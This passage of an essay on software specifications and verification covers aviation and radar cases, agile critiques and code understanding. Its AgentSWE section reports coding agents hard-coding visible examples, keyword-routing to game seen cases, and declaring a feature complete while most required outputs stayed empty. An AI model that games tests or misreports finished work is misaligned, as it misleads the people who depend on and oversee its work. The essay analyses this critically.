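Teachers often illustrate the scheme with Lufthansa Flight 2904, which ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Two of the 70 people on board died. *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020), a University of Waterloo course, analyses the rule for reverse thrust, which slows a plane by directing engine air forwards.

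| Part of the argument | Statement |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway |
| Specification | Reverse thrust is available exactly when the sensors detect wheel pulses |
| Assumption about the sensors | They detect pulses exactly when the wheels are turning |
| Assumption about the aircraft | Its wheels are turning exactly when it is moving on the runway |

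The requirement follows from the other three statements. But tyres can slide across a film of water without turning, which makes the last assumption false. Software that met this specification would then prevent reverse thrust while the plane was moving fast along the ground.

On the real aircraft, an Airbus A320, reverse thrust required the plane's weight to compress the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs. It did not depend on whether the wheels were turning. The spoilers, wing panels that help slow the plane, needed either both shock absorbers compressed or the wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots. The wheel brakes had a separate wheel-speed condition.

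The crew expected a crosswind, so they landed fast and leaning to the right. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left leg followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between, the plane travelled 755 metres of the 2,800-metre runway without reverse thrust or spoilers, and the pilots could not override the software. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after the left leg touched down.

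With these details corrected, the false assumption is that a plane moving along the runway has weight on both legs. The example still supports Jackson and Zave, since checking the software against its specification would not have exposed the problem. It is weaker evidence about what caused the crash, because investigators mainly blamed the crew for landing too fast and too far along the runway instead of going around. The designers also had a good reason to be strict, because reverse thrust must not come on in the air. A looser condition would have helped this plane on the ground but made reverse thrust in the air more likely.

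Daniel Jackson (2007), a computer scientist, used the same accident in a talk. He attributed under 3% of software failures to bugs in code and over 90% to poor understanding of requirements. Such figures depend heavily on who classifies the causes, since one analyst could attribute the Warsaw crash to requirements and another to pilot error or weather.

Engineers can look for false assumptions before an accident reveals them. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, considers a car that releases its own handbrake when the engine speeds up, because that usually means the driver wants to leave. The engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts. An engineer can discover this at a desk by writing the assumption down and asking what else makes an engine speed up. A proof tool can then check whether the written assumptions and the specification imply the requirement, but finding out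 whether the assumptions are true requires observing cars and drivers. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Jackson makes the same point about a radiotherapy system, which people must judge by whether patients receive the right dose in the right place, not by examining its software.

### The moon over Greenland

Writing down assumptions helps only with the ones somebody thinks of. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar was picking up echoes from the rising moon. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

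Brian Cantwell Smith argues in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that no proof would have prevented this. Every program relies on a model of the world that necessarily leaves most things out, but the program acts in the whole world. A proof compares a program with a specification, and people write both in terms of the same model. If the model omits the moon, the proof can succeed and the alarm will still go off. A simulation has the same limit because it also runs on a model. Smith wanted computer scientists to call the result of a proof "relative consistency", and thought that calling it correctness was "somewhere between misleading and immoral".

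One of his examples is a program that must split a number into two factors. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. The person writing the specification then rules out 1, and the program returns −1 and −14. The example shows that specifications easily go wrong, but not that they must. The writer can complete this one by excluding negative numbers and saying what should happen with a prime such as 13.

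The specification for Smith's refrigerator is harder to complete. A buyer can specify the temperature, volume, price and power consumption, and still receive a machine that weighs more than a ton or flings projectiles when someone opens the door. A customer who put a running toaster inside a working refrigerator could complain that it didn't keep to the specified temperature. Contracts for refrigerators work because both sides share a great deal of common sense.

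Smith wrote that the programs of his day had no common sense. Today's coding agents do much better, and an agent designing a refrigerator would know without being told that the refrigerator shouldn't fling projectiles. But a test suite still checks only what people put in it, and an agent trained on it can learn to ignore requirements that it understands but the tests leave out.

Smith's limit applies to any specification, and he says it also applies to people, who reason from partial models too. A human reviewer who had never thought of the moon would have approved the warning system. He still considers proof very useful, because trying to prove a program correct forces people to spell out their model and often exposes bugs. He calls it added insurance on top of experience in real use. *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996), a response to Smith, points out that collections of computer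 failures also include many mundane ones caused by imprecision or carelessness. Better checking could prevent some of those.

### People learn what they want by using software

The race organiser in the first section didn't realise the list needed names until after pinning it up. Dave Thomas, who helped write the 2001 Manifesto for Agile Software Development, thinks most projects are like this. In his early 2025 essay, *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise*, he argues that "people don't know what they want", and that companies replacing programmers with AI are repeating an old mistake.

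Thomas thinks the mistake was the waterfall process, in which a project moves through fixed stages from requirements to design, code, testing and delivery. Each stage turns the previous stage's document into a more detailed one, so a small misunderstanding at the start grows and surfaces only at the end. Thomas traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Winston Royce, whose first diagram showed the stages in sequence. Royce then explained that later stages would reveal errors in earlier ones, sometimes many steps back, but Thomas thinks few of the people who adopted the diagram had read that part.

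As evidence, Thomas cites a 1995 survey by the Standish Group, a research firm, which found that almost a third of software projects were cancelled and only one in six finished on time and within budget. The survey shows that many projects failed when the waterfall process was common, but not why. A project can run late because a manager promised an impossible date, and one that finishes on time can still deliver something nobody uses. Thomas believes that the successful teams rescued their projects by quietly ignoring the official process and talking to one another, but this is also hard to test.

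A better argument is that software changes the people who use it. Van Lamsweerde suggests asking what new features drivers might want once they are used to an automatic handbrake. Interviewing them beforehand would not answer this, because they don't have those wishes yet. Jackson makes a similar point about domain knowledge, which has to describe the world as it will be once the software is in use. He says traffic patterns and people's habits are notoriously hard to predict.

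Thomas worries that AI will remove the people who used to notice such things. Someone describes what they think they need and runs whatever the AI produces, often without understanding it. The code then becomes part of a larger system. He answers the suggestion that AI should write the tests too with "Have you gone mad??" The experiments on coding agents that check their own work support him here, since an agent's tests tend to repeat its misunderstanding of the request.

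His own history also contains the best reply, which is that agile developers kept their tests but gave up the long wait before anyone could react. Thomas describes each of their steps as a miniature waterfall that ran from requirements to tests in minutes, and they often released the result to users many times a day. AI could shorten the wait further by producing a version for the customer to try within the hour. One reader commented below the essay that writing the tests first works very well with AI because it defines the outcome and keeps the task small.

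Supporters of specifications have accepted much of this criticism. An O'Reilly article on specification-driven development, in which people write the specification and AI writes the code, says the process has to be circular, with developers changing the specification whenever users clarify what they want or a bug fix leads to a new test. It concedes that the industry has historically been bad at understanding the problem, and it leaves open when automated tests are inappropriate and people should judge a system's fitness instead.

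User feedback can become a check, as it did when the Qwen team trained a model on engineers' reactions. But it comes only from people who use the product and covers only what they notice. It can also mislead, as viewing time does on a video platform.

Thomas is therefore right about any specification that a team finishes before anyone has used the software. The objection is much weaker if the team revises the specification after each trial. But an agent can run a test suite hundreds of times in an afternoon, and its team may be tempted to count those runs as progress even if no user has seen the program.

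### Can agents build what a written goal asks for?

Thomas is concerned with wishes that nobody has written down. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in October, tested an easier case, where the customer's goal is written down. Coding agents had to build other agents, which are programs that combine a model with tools to do one recurring job, such as translating scientific PDFs.

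The benchmark has 25 tasks. In ten, the builder creates a new agent, and in another ten it adds features to an existing product such as OpenHands. For these 20 tasks, the builder receives a written requirement and two example cases, and it can test its work on the examples and get feedback. The evaluators then freeze the result and run it on six hidden cases, which include things the requirement asks for but the examples leave out. An AI judge scores what the delivered agent did, from 0 to 100, against a checklist based on the requirement. An agent that doesn't start, runs out of time or produces nothing readable scores 0.

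In the other five tasks, the builder tries to raise a working agent's score on an established benchmark. The builder's result is how much of the gap to a perfect score it closes, as a percentage, so a negative result means it made the agent worse.

| Model used as builder | New agents | Added features | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 | −4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 | −7.1% |
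| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.9% |

Builders did far better on the cases they could see. In 11 attempts to build new agents, the builder finished with at least 90 points on the example cases, but the agents it delivered averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. One of these agents had the two examples written into its code. On the PinchBench benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and gave each visible type its own set of instructions. It gained 59.4 points on the cases it had seen and lost 15.1 on the others.

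The team traced 270 runs of the new agents on hidden cases, and 58.1% failed a basic check, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time. Other failures were less obvious. One builder added a feature to OpenWiki, a documentation tool, and declared the work complete. The feature passed every basic check but left four of the five required kinds of output empty in every hidden case.

None of the five models is among the strongest at the end of 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now. Results also varied widely between attempts. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5.6 Sol did the same task three times and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. That model also competed in the main comparison, where it judged the new agents and had drafted the task materials, although the researchers checked the drafts. The tasks are also hard. Giving them to skilled people with the same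 two examples and time limits would show how much of the shortfall is due to the agents.

The difference between visible and hidden cases is harder to explain away. The builders had the customer's wishes in writing and still built mainly for the examples. In eight of its ten attempts at adding features, DeepSeek-V4-Pro received feedback during development that it had violated a requirement, and the finished product still violated it. This supports the critics' view of current practice. It also counts against the idea that checks can't capture a purpose, because an automatic check exposed the failures using cases the builder hadn't seen.

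Examples were useful even though builders overfitted to them. With no examples, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0 on PDF translation and 4.2 on producing editable slides, averaged over three attempts. With two examples, it scored 34.3 and 33.5. Two more examples didn't improve the PDFs and made the slides worse. A customer who supplies a couple of examples and keeps others back will probably get a better product, and can use the others to check how good it is.

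### The understanding in developers' heads

In his 1985 essay "Programming as Theory Building", the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers' most important product is a theory rather than code. By "theory" he meant the ability to explain how the program relates to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how to change it sensibly. He described a team that took over another team's compiler to extend it. The new team had the code, full documentation and advice from the original team, but it often proposed additions that would have spoiled the design. The original team saw at once how to do the same things simply within the existing structure. Naur concluded that a program dies when the people who hold its theory leave, even if it keeps running, and that documents alone can't restore the theory.

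A story in Jackson's 1995 book shows why tests can miss this. The manager of a company's computing department proudly showed Jackson a flowchart of perhaps two hundred symbols for working out the weekly payroll. Fred, the programmer who had drawn it, wasn't sure he understood it, and nobody else did. The manager was less impressed by another programmer, Jane, because the hard problems he gave her always turned out to be simple once she had solved them. Fred's and Jane's programs could both pass every test, but the difference would appear when the pay rules changed and somebody had to alter the code.

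A coding agent that starts each conversation afresh is in a worse position than Naur's second team, because it can't ask whoever wrote the code about it. The agent in the BOBA study that redesigned its own recent feature had this problem. But agents in that study did nearly as well on their own correct code as on the developers' code, so the problem may matter little for the next request.

None of this shows what happens to people who stop reading their code. Meiklejohn did read the change that broke his concert app and still missed the fault. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow teams that read their code and teams that don't for a year or more, and compare how long each group takes to diagnose a serious fault.

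Defenders of verification reply that reading code was never a reliable way to understand it. The O'Reilly article cites the engineer Kellan Elliott-McRae, who doubts that code review has ever been worth the effort and, like Kleppmann, compares AI-written code to compiler output, which hardly anyone reads. AgentSWE provides some evidence that reading is unreliable. An AI judge read the source code of all the new agents and scored its quality. Excluding the weakest builder, the average code score was 44.2 for agents that scored zero on the hidden cases and 45.8 for those that scored above zero. The judge's scores hardly distinguished programs that did some of the job from programs that did none of it, though a skilled person might have judged the code better.

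The comparison with compilers is less convincing. Programmers can ignore a compiler's output because they wrote the source code, and the compiler translates it by fixed rules. An agent working from an English description makes many decisions that the description left open. If nobody looks at those decisions, the team may not know they were made.

Teams can record some of this understanding. The O'Reilly article describes Plumb, a tool that helps developers review the decisions behind the current version of a program, including their conversations with the AI. An agent can also read a whole code base and answer questions about it. Naur would say that such records can never be complete, and if he was right, no specification can be either. But a team only needs enough understanding to make the next change safely. The team maintaining a proved compression library that follows a fixed standard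 may need little of it for years, whereas a team maintaining a payroll system needs it every time the rules change.

### How bad a failure is, and for whom

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, predicts in his April 2026 talk *It's time to be right* that defects will limit the usefulness of AI agents more than lack of ability will. He sorts agents by how often their work has defects and how serious those defects are, then asks who would use each kind.

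| | Minor defects | Serious defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | People whose work tolerates sloppy results, such as one-off scripts | Almost nobody |
| **Rare** | Everybody | Experts who can review, debug and run the software |

Most benchmarks measure only how often an agent fails. Suppose one agent fails 50 of 1,000 tasks, and each failure costs $20 to fix. A second agent fails only 10, but each failure costs $5,000. The second agent scores 99% and the first 95%, yet the second agent's failures cost $50,000 in total, compared with $1,000 for the first.

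Brooker also criticises pass@10, a score that counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. An agent with an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt would score 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. That score is useful if a reliable check can pick out a successful attempt. Without such a check, the customer may receive any of the ten, and the errors in the bad ones may be costly and hard to see.

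Tests of code changes rarely cover what happens after release. Brooker lists running costs, security, speed and availability among the things that customers care about but benchmarks measure poorly. Two versions of a program might pass the same tests even though one needs two servers and the other needs six. At $500 a month for each server, the second would cost $24,000 more a year.

These criticisms are about current practice, and Brooker treats them that way. He asks for benchmarks that record how severe each failure is and for a systematic study of the ways agents fail. Most of the remedies he describes are forms of verification, including specifications, tests of general properties and a reasoning tool built on the proof assistant Lean. They are AWS projects, so he has a commercial interest in recommending them, but they fit his argument. A team can also test running costs easily, for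 example by rejecting any version that needs more than two servers.

Harm to other people is harder to put into a score. Smith mentions traffic lights that detect waiting vehicles by the metal in them. Bicycles often contain too little iron to trigger the detector. If 97 of every 100 vehicles at a junction are cars and the other three are bicycles, a light that detects every car but no bicycles works for 97% of traffic. Only cyclists are affected by the failures. They may wait at a red light that never changes, while drivers would have no reason to complain.

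Reporting results separately for cars and bicycles would reveal this, but only if someone thought to count the bicycles. Engineers could then give failures that affect cyclists more weight in the score. But no test can determine how much a cyclist's wait should count against a driver's, or whether the town should pay for better detectors. That part of the objection would apply to any specification, because people have to settle those questions before they can write the answers into it.
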